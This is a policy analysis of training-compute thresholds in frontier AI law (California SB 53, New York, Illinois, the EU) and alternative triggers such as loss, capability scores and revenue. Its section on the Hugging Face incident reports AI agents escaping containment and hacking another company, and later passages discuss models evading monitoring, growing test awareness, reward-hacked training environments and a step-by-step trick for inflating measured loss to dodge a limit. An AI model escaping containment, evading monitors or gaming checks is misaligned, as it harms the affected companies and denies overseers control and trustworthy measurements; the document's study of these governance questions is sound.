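Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year after that veto. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with that much compute. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

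A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

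California's law does not require any test before training a model that crosses its compute threshold. A large frontier developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. Its framework must also explain how it reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

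The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it lets developers choose the tests and does not forbid release after a bad result. A company that promises to test models before using them internally, but doesn't, can face a penalty of up to $1 million. That is small compared with the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run at the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a cost test as well. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law uses California's definition of covered models. *Illinois Enacts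 AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) states that New York still requires over $100 million in compute costs, but this appears to describe the version before the amendments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with nearly the same definitions as California. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent firm.

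| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Required outside audit | No | No | Yearly |

The Illinois auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls. They need expertise in AI safety but do not have to test the model themselves. A developer could therefore pass the audit with a dangerous model that it had assessed and reported as the law requires.

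Illinois and New York also require filings, and these requirements can apply before training. From January 2027, large frontier developers in Illinois must file a statement identifying themselves and their contacts, according to Levi and colleagues. Clark Hill, another law firm, says this requirement limits developing frontier models as well as deploying and operating them. The amended RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Neither filing requires any testing.

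### A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A hypothetical company with $1 billion in revenue plans a model with 200 billion active parameters and 25 trillion tokens of training data. By the 6ND rule, training it takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 10,000 H100 chips run at 40 percent of a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, training lasts about 87 days and passes the EU threshold on day 29. The company has never trained a larger model and wants to sell this one in both the EU and California.

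| Stage | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| The company commits its chips | It notifies the Commission within two weeks | No duty |
| Training | It has to prepare for evaluation and secure the model | No duty |
| Use inside the company | No separate approval under the threshold rules | No risk summary |
| Release | It evaluates the model and reduces systemic risks; if it signed the code, it reports first | No transparency report |
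| A serious incident | It must report the incident | It may report voluntarily |

The company may tell the Commission well before day 29, because it knows from the start that the run will exceed the threshold. If it waits until the model is finished, it will be late. In California, the same model's training compute is less than a third of the threshold. California's law also counts later reinforcement learning, so the company would become a frontier developer if it planned more than 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training. With revenue of $1 billion, it would then also have the duties of a large frontier developer.

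This difference reflects a choice about which models deserve attention. Heim and Koessler distinguish between thresholds above, at and below the frontier. In 2024, they put the frontier at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so the EU threshold covered the leading models of the time, while the threshold in the US order would first apply to the next generation. Neither threshold has changed as training runs have grown, and people now dispute whether to lower the American one to 10²⁵.

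### Advice on moving the EU line

In contrast, Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they thought 10²⁵ would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their study does not represent the Commission's position, and the threshold is still 10²⁵.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to always catch models of a certain ability has to fall as training methods improve, while one meant to catch the leading models has to rise as training runs grow. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year and the largest runs grow fourfold. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, the first threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after a year, and the second would rise to 4 × 10²⁵. They would be 12 times apart after one year and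 144 times apart after two.

Erben and colleagues recommend that the threshold follow the leading models. They would lower it only as a last resort, because that would cover many old models, and would rely on other rules as dangerous abilities spread to smaller training runs. This makes sense if evaluators are scarce and the most advanced models carry the least familiar risks. But a model does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one. The advice is also weaker now because Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a threshold at that level could exempt some of the world's most capable models from the presumption.

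Raising the threshold tenfold would help only briefly, because the largest training runs would grow by the same factor in 17 to 20 months if their compute increases fourfold to fivefold a year. Erben and colleagues therefore want the EU to review the threshold twice a year and publish the range it expects, so that developers can plan. They also considered tying the threshold automatically to the largest known run, for example at a tenth of its compute. This would keep pace with growth, but developers could not be sure which rules would apply to a planned run, and a leading company could shift the threshold by choosing what to disclose. They therefore lean toward continuous assessment by a permanent expert body with the power to act between reviews.

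They also propose that developers notify the Commission in stages. A first notice, before training, would list the chips, their expected efficiency, the planned duration and the basic design. A fuller report would follow when training ends, and another when the model is final. In one place the study recommends giving the first notice three to four weeks before training, but in another it prefers a few days to two weeks before. The earlier date is more useful if evaluators need a month to prepare, but the developer's estimate will be less certain.

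### Putting SB 53 into practice

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a rule will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler include both among their reasons for using compute. California published recommendations in November 2026, but only the legislature can change the law.

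*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should carry out SB 53. Singer and his co-authors see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Regulating too early could lock in bad rules, and waiting could expose people to serious harm, so the law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose what they find. Government bodies then need a way to check those disclosures.

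The report describes this checking as unfinished. California needs more people and organizations able to evaluate models, and it needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Officials also have to decide which companies the policies should cover, how detailed the published frameworks should be, and which incident reports to deal with first. Singer and colleagues add that the state will need a response to AI that fully automates AI research, since capabilities could then advance very quickly. Quarterly summaries of internal risks might then be too infrequent, because several stronger models could be in use before the next summary is due.

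## Dangerous models that a training-compute threshold misses

A compute threshold misses any dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold. This becomes more likely as training methods improve. It can also happen when a model gets much of its ability from something other than its own training run.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose methods become a times as efficient each year. A model that takes C₀ FLOP to train today will take C₀/aᵗ FLOP after t years, so the compute it needs falls tenfold in

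ln 10 / ln a years

If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold in ln 10/ln 3 years, or about 2.1 years. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train when a law passes will then take 10²⁵ about two years later and 10²⁴ about two years after that.

The American threshold of 10²⁶ dates from the executive order of October 2023, 3.1 years before December 2026. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, so the table repeats the calculation for several of them:

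| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in December 2026 to match a 10²⁶ FLOP run of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Small controlled runs | 5.1 years | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.7× | Ho and colleagues' estimate from loss | 2.3 years | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | Cautious figure for large developers | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | Scores on many tests | 1.3 years | 3.9 × 10²³ |
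| 10× | Best guess including post-training | 1.0 year | 7.9 × 10²² |

Lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ would therefore restore its original coverage only if methods have improved by less than about 2.1× a year. If they have improved by 3× a year, a developer can now match the 2023 model with a third of the EU threshold's compute.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because methods that work better at larger scales save less compute for someone trying to match an old model with a smaller training run. With Davidson's hypothetical efficiency gains of 3.3× a year for growing runs and 2.5× a year at a fixed budget, the tenfold fall in required compute takes 2.5 years instead of 1.9.

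Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on the essay, lists small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters), which beats Falcon 180B (180 billion). These examples show how quickly methods improve, but they compare newer models with older ones, and by parameter count instead of training compute. The strongest models of any one year could still come from large training runs.

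A regulator could lower the threshold regularly. Epoch AI agrees that this would deal with the problem if better pretraining were the only change. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ and fell threefold a year would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. But California's legislature would have to pass each change or write the schedule into the law, and every reduction would bring more models under the rules.

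### Reinforcement learning

California's law counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but an operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more ability than one used for pretraining. In a comparison by Epoch AI, GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1, set to reason at length, scored 77 percent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and o1 scored 95 percent. Epoch AI thinks o1's extra training probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though it is not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Using the same compute for more pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

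Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If o1 took 10 percent more, its total would be about 4.2 × 10²⁵, well below the Californian threshold. Similarly, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent, with about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model.

However, developers may be able to get such gains from so little extra compute only once. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds just 9 percent to the total when reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, but it makes the total 5.5 times larger when the two start out equal. A compute threshold will detect the larger increase. The philosopher Toby Ord also estimates, from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the benefit of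 100 times more inference compute. If he is right, developers cannot repeat the early gains without very large training runs.

The arithmetic is right, but the reply assumes that reinforcement learning will not become more efficient. Some of Anthropic's recent models are evidence against relying on that assumption, because they advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning.

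### Inference compute and tools

Letting a model reason for longer requires no further training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord offers a rule of thumb for how much this is worth: each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If a model trained with C FLOP gets k times its usual inference compute, it should perform like a model trained with

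C × k^0.7 FLOP

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 27 times its usual inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 720 times. If a normal answer takes 10,000 tokens, the first model would need about 270,000 tokens and the second about 7.2 million.

Whether this saves compute overall depends on how many answers someone needs. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, so that a normal answer takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and one with 27 times the compute takes 5.4 × 10¹⁶. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals the additional compute for about 1.7 billion answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number, but an attacker who needs a few thousand answers would use very little of the saved compute, so this gap matters most for deliberate misuse.

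In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the one in the revoked US order accounts for inference. Ansari also summarizes earlier research on how developers can reach frontier abilities while staying below a training-compute threshold. They can use more inference, fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, or enlarge an existing model.

Many inference techniques stop helping after a certain point. Ord adds that using a hundred times as much compute per task means a company can handle only a hundredth as many tasks with the same chips. This would limit the harm from running huge numbers of copies, but not the harm from a single successful weapon design.

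If the threshold also counted inference compute, the same model could be above it for one user and below it for another. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models that developers have post-trained to make use of long reasoning. This would cover some of the models that a single training threshold misses, but it would make the rule more complicated.

Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add controls where people use the models. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference can build on technology that commercial providers already run. They work much better when the provider cooperates. None would be adequate against a capable state running a model itself, and a provider has no control over a model on someone's own computer.

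Tools create a similar gap. Epoch AI points to Claude Code, which makes a Claude model a far better programmer by giving it access to outside tools and databases. Testers can include such tools when they evaluate a model above the threshold, but the rules do not require anyone to test a model below it, with or without tools.

### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

Distillation lets a small model benefit from a larger model's training, but the compute used for that training normally isn't counted toward the small model's total. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models this way, using a much larger model called Behemoth.

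Suppose a large model is trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a small one is trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 10 trillion tokens generated by the large one. If the large model has 100 billion active parameters, generating those tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding this to the small model's total, as the EU's recital suggests, gives 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the European threshold.

Counting all of the large model's training compute toward the small model's total would put the small model above both the European and Californian thresholds. It would also put every other model that learned from the large one above them, including tiny models that only sort email. Simply adding compute therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned nearly all of the large model's abilities from one that has learned few.

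Defenders of thresholds can answer that somebody had to train the large model first, and that its developer should have reviewed it then, which gives society some warning that the ability exists. But that review covers the large model and its safeguards. A smaller copy may have nearly the same dangerous ability without the refusals and monitoring, and a different company may own it. The defense is therefore fairly good for copies that the original developer makes and controls, but much weaker for copies that others make.

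### Biological and other narrow models

The EU and Californian rules cover only general-purpose models, so a specialized model can fall outside them whatever its size. The main worry is models trained on DNA or protein sequences, which might help an expert design a harmful biological agent. These models also take little compute to train. Training a 40-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of sequence data takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, about one four-hundredth of California's threshold.

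The revoked US order's separate threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models would have covered this example. Setting a lower threshold for a risky field is a sensible fix, but it works only if compute is a useful guide to risk within that field. Cohere argues that a model's risk depends heavily on its training data, which is a strong objection in biology. A large model trained on harmless plant proteins could exceed the threshold, while a small one trained on data about dangerous viruses could fall below it.

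A threshold for general-purpose models can still catch some dangerous combinations of models. If testers give a large language model access to a biological model, they can see whether the pair would help a novice. They would learn less about how much the biological model would help an expert, who can use it directly.

### Unclear accounting

The legal status of a model can depend on which compute its developer counts. Suppose pretraining takes 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵. Suppose also that other models wrote some of the training text, using a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Counting that compute raises the total to 1.08 × 10²⁶, which is above the Californian threshold. Epoch AI reports roughly this ratio for Microsoft's phi-4, though phi-4 relied unusually heavily on text written by other models.

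Other preparatory work is harder to classify. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used AI to create practice environments for it, including tools, tasks and grading rules. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite training text. OpenAI researchers partly credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models, whose compute the usual total omits.

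The precision of the arithmetic matters too. Chips can work with numbers stored in 16 bits or, less accurately, in 8. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov notes that older chips usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. A simple count treats the two kinds of operation as equal, so the same chip running for the same number of hours could produce very different totals depending on the precision used.

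A regulator can settle most of these questions by choosing one definition and applying it to everyone. Small errors then matter only for models close to the threshold, and the regulator could ask developers to report any run within a factor of two or three of it. Epoch AI still considers compute useful for choosing which models to examine. But nobody understands well how much each kind of compute adds to a model's abilities, and a consistent total would not show this.

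### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow.

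According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it does nothing to slow its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A company might therefore need enormous data centers without having any single run above the threshold.

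McCandlish did not say which models were below 10²⁶ or how far below they were. According to backslashN, the total includes post-training, but it is unclear from the statement how Anthropic counts synthetic data, distillation or the precision of its arithmetic. The statement also covers only released models, while Anthropic's strongest model in November was internal.

Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, thinks the largest Claude models probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The word "most" would allow this for Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below that threshold. He had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. So even a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, which is a problem for any regulator that has to find undeclared runs.

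If Nesov is right, the threshold still applies to the first model with a new level of ability but not to later models of the same ability. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then cut the compute needed to about a third. A developer using them could now build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and any further gain in efficiency would take it below the threshold. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining it has delayed to January, to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

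backslashN worries more about international agreements. Some proposals for slowing AI development would let everyone share new methods, on the assumption that inspectors can monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. At 40 percent of a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ takes about 2,900, which would be much easier to hide. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. That is a fair answer for the next year or so, but it weakens with each further gain in efficiency.

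### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ training-compute threshold alone had left the incident outside the rules. If he is right, a model capable of breaking into another company's systems was trained with too little compute for the law to cover it.

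However, SB 53 also limits mandatory reports to certain kinds of serious incident, so a hack that injures nobody may not qualify even if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If both the compute threshold and the definition of a reportable incident exclude an incident, lowering the threshold would not be enough, and the legislature would have to change the definition too.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, Wiener's original bill, which Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 was stricter in other ways but had the same compute threshold, so if the model fell below SB 53's threshold, it would have fallen below SB 1047's too.

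Such incidents may become more common. Singer and colleagues list unauthorized access to outside databases among the risks that have gone from hypothetical to documented in the year since SB 53 passed. On November 18, the Governor of California announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

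### Catching too many models

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed various thresholds, and cites estimates that about 30 public models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025 and only two had exceeded 10²⁶.

| Threshold | Period | Median forecast | 90 percent interval |
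|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| One tenth of the largest run so far | New models each year, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

The forecast has three steps. Kumar and Manning first project that the compute used for AI will grow about 4.1× a year. They then assign 40 percent of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

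The number of models above a relative threshold stays steady because it doesn't depend on the total compute used for training that year. In Kumar and Manning's data, models within a factor of ten of the largest run accounted for about 90 percent of training compute in 2023. If each of these models uses an average of 6 percent of the year's total, there will be about 15 of them, whether the total is 10²⁶ or 10²⁸ FLOP. With a fixed threshold, a larger total allows more models to exceed it.

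The number of models that a law covers may differ from these forecasts. The database contains only notable models, so Kumar and Manning may have undercounted models, especially smaller ones. Companies that modify existing models could add to the number, but some models will never be available in the EU or the US. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep spreading compute across model sizes as they did up to 2023. If more of them follow Anthropic and build leading models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the forecast of 81 will be too high.

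Covering 165 models would strain a regulator with few experts, but many of those models might still deserve attention. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2028 will be equivalent to one of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods of April 2025, which is more than almost any public model had used by that date. A relative threshold would keep the workload steady by exempting such models once someone trains a much larger one.

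### The dispute over an American threshold of 10²⁵

Anthropic described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. IT之家 reports McCandlish's argument that the higher threshold can miss very capable models, and that rules should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. He expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. An efficient developer has more strong models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Anthropic is arguing for a rule that would cover more of its own models, although a large company can bear the costs more easily than a small one.

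David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, makes that objection. On November 30, after Amodei had called for federal safety legislation, Sacks warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers. Established companies could absorb those costs and might gain an advantage. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he also said the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models.

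McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened this last point. Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold, so a threshold near 10²⁷ would have missed them. The largest runs may well be near 10²⁷, though, as Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's next model suggests.

The objection about cost is stronger. On Heim and Koessler's figures, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and falling chip prices would bring that to about $3 million by the end of 2026. If testing and reporting cost a developer $2 million per model, they would add two thirds to the compute cost of a 10²⁵ run at the 2026 price, but only about 7 percent to that of a 10²⁶ run. A small company might therefore decide not to train a 10²⁵ model.

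An exemption for small companies would remove most of this burden. California's revenue test already has this effect, and Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. If a federal law kept a similar test, Sacks's objection would mainly concern companies close to the limit and the lighter duties that apply to everyone. Without one, he would be right that the law would reach companies with far fewer resources than Anthropic.

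The choice between the two sides depends partly on how many models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP will come from small companies, and on what compliance would cost their developers. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 84 such models by the end of 2028 but don't break them down by company size. The European Commission's records could show who the developers are and what compliance costs them, because developers that sell in the EU already have to notify it about models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A similar American rule would cost less for companies that already do the European work than for newcomers.

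The most important unknown is how many models in that range are dangerous. Evaluators could test how much a sample of them helps with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, giving the models good tools and plenty of inference compute. If several came close to a dangerous level, the case for 10²⁵ would be strong even if that threshold were expensive to apply. If none did, the lower threshold would mostly add paperwork for now, though with efficiency tripling each year, that result might hold for only a year or two.

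## Loss, capability and developer size as triggers for review

A law can set criteria for which models need review without using training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of thresholds based on the resources used to make a model, such as FLOP, and on the model's effects, measured for instance by its number of users. Thresholds can also be based on the model's loss or test scores, or on the developer's revenue or research spending.

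Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024. It calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advises lawmakers to decide what a rule should achieve before choosing a threshold. It also says lawmakers should be able to change both the metric and the cutoff later.

A good trigger would be known before training, hard to game, comparable across developers and closely related to the actual danger. Compute meets the first three criteria fairly well, but not the fourth. The number of users does badly on almost all of them. Nobody knows it before release, and one user may be enough for a biological attack. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no outside users.

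### Pachocki's limits

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using loss to compare developers and to set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone goes past it. They would then set further limits in the same way.

Pachocki's example of a milestone, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He expects today's main methods of checking alignment to work less well as loss falls, and models to become more aware of being tested. The limit would hold back new models until oversight improves.

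Loss has a clear advantage over compute as a trigger because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods. A developer with a more efficient method could build a stronger model under a compute limit, but under a loss limit it could only reach the same loss with less compute. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss a much better direction than compute for this reason.

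The proposal does not specify who would decide whether a developer had reached a limit or a milestone. OpenAI employees said it was not yet a specific plan. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, developers would have to either stop for a very long time or resume on weak evidence.

### Comparing and gaming loss

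Published losses are hard to compare, but an independent body could measure every developer's models on the same text and correct for their different tokenizers. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared test set fairly easily.

A rule could also avoid comparing companies by tracking each company's own loss curve. For example, it could require a review whenever a company's loss falls by 0.03. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, that would mean a review about every 2.3 months, and at its average rate since 2022, about every eight months.

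Gaming is a harder problem because developers, who normally want a low loss, would want the measured loss to stay high under a limit. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. If it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing Z is infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. The model could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice that trick, but a developer could use a milder version:

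1. The developer adds a meaningless symbol to the model's vocabulary and gives it a probability of 3 percent at every position.
2. It multiplies every other probability by 0.97 so that they still add up to one.
3. The loss rises by −ln 0.97, or about 0.03, on any text that does not contain the symbol.
4. When people use the model, the developer blocks the symbol and scales the other probabilities back up. This restores the original model exactly.

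At OpenAI's 2026 rate, this would hide more than two months of progress with almost no downside. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan makes the same general objection, that changes in training can make the loss worse without making the model weaker.

Some changes would be hard to classify as gaming. For example, a developer might have legitimate reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to adopt an unusual tokenizer.

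Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give a suspicious model extra training to see whether hidden abilities appear. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages it. That may be true, but detecting sabotage requires much more access than checking a compute total.

### What a limit on loss would leave out

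A loss limit does not restrict reinforcement learning. As Kaplan points out, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Ivanov used his estimate of progress at constant loss to work out how much a limit on loss could slow progress. If his results for open-weight models apply to the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Improvements that would normally take a year would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34 months. He is unsure whether the results carry over, especially once developers can improve their models only through post-training and longer reasoning.

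The limit could also make the remaining progress more dangerous. Kaplan expects developers to respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed practice environment can reward the wrong behavior. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is a serious objection, but developers were already increasing reinforcement learning quickly without a limit, so it is unclear how much more they would do because of one.

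According to Lorica, Kaplan also points out that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, progress that developers have made but not yet used. If methods improve threefold a year and a limit lasts a year, the first training run afterwards can use the threefold gain all at once. Someone could also steal the methods and use them before the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods too.

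They still support Pachocki's proposal because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare, and they expect that companies could improve a flawed standard once it existed. Davidmanheim would go further and begin by halting all training until developers have agreed on rules.

These objections are weaker if loss triggers a review instead of a halt. A developer has less reason to disguise its loss if it only faces a round of tests, and a mistaken trigger wastes some of the testers' time. But a review based only on loss would still miss o3, so the rule needs a second trigger for changes in post-training.

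### Kaplan's alternative measures

Kaplan wants to prevent AI from improving itself repeatedly without human oversight. For that purpose, he would keep tracking loss and add three other measures:

- the model's overall capability after all training
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research

The first measure would pick up a model like o3. The second would help show whether people can still detect misbehavior, and Pachocki's milestone also concerns this. The third is the most direct sign that one model is helping to build the next.

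Anthropic already publishes some related information in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations monitor these figures from inside the company. This would make the figures harder to falsify, but two companies could still define "research performed by AI" differently. METR's long and uncertain study of Anthropic's acceleration shows how difficult Kaplan's third measure is to estimate.

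None of Kaplan's additional measures is available before training. He suggests combining them with Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would begin when a new model is finished. A review during that period could not prevent the model from being built, but it could still stop the developer from using it to build a successor.

### Capability scores and evaluation results

A trigger based on capability is more directly related to danger than one based on loss or compute. It could use a general index or a test of a specific dangerous ability. A general index is easier to compare across developers, but a model can have a modest overall score and still be very good at designing pathogens.

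The score needed to trigger review could rise as the best models improve. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so this definition would cover models within roughly 14 points of the best one. In November 2025, when the top score was 154, the threshold would have been about 140, and a model could have qualified regardless of its training compute. Like a relative compute threshold, a rising score threshold would stop covering older models even though they are as dangerous as before.

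A model has no score until it exists, but a regulator can partly solve this problem by using the score of the developer's previous model. If a company releases a new model every six months and its scores rise by 14 points a year, the next model should score about 7 points higher. Reviewers should start preparing for the next training run once the company's latest model is within 7 points of a dangerous level. If scores rise 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the margin has to be about 13 points. This method would not work for a company's first model, and it could miss a sudden improvement.

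A developer can also easily lower a model's capability scores by making little effort to bring out its abilities. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to choose the metrics and criteria instead of only checking tests that the company selected. They also recommend reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident. An incident can reveal an ability that the tests missed, but by then someone may already have been harmed.

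### Revenue and research spending

A regulator can identify a large company before it trains a model, because the company's revenue and spending appear in accounts that auditors already know how to check. A better training method also does not move the company below a threshold based on revenue or spending.

Brundage and colleagues give another reason to review companies as a whole. Risk depends on how a company's AI systems, hardware and management interact. Testers who examine only a released model would miss weak security around its parameters or careless use of a stronger model inside the company.

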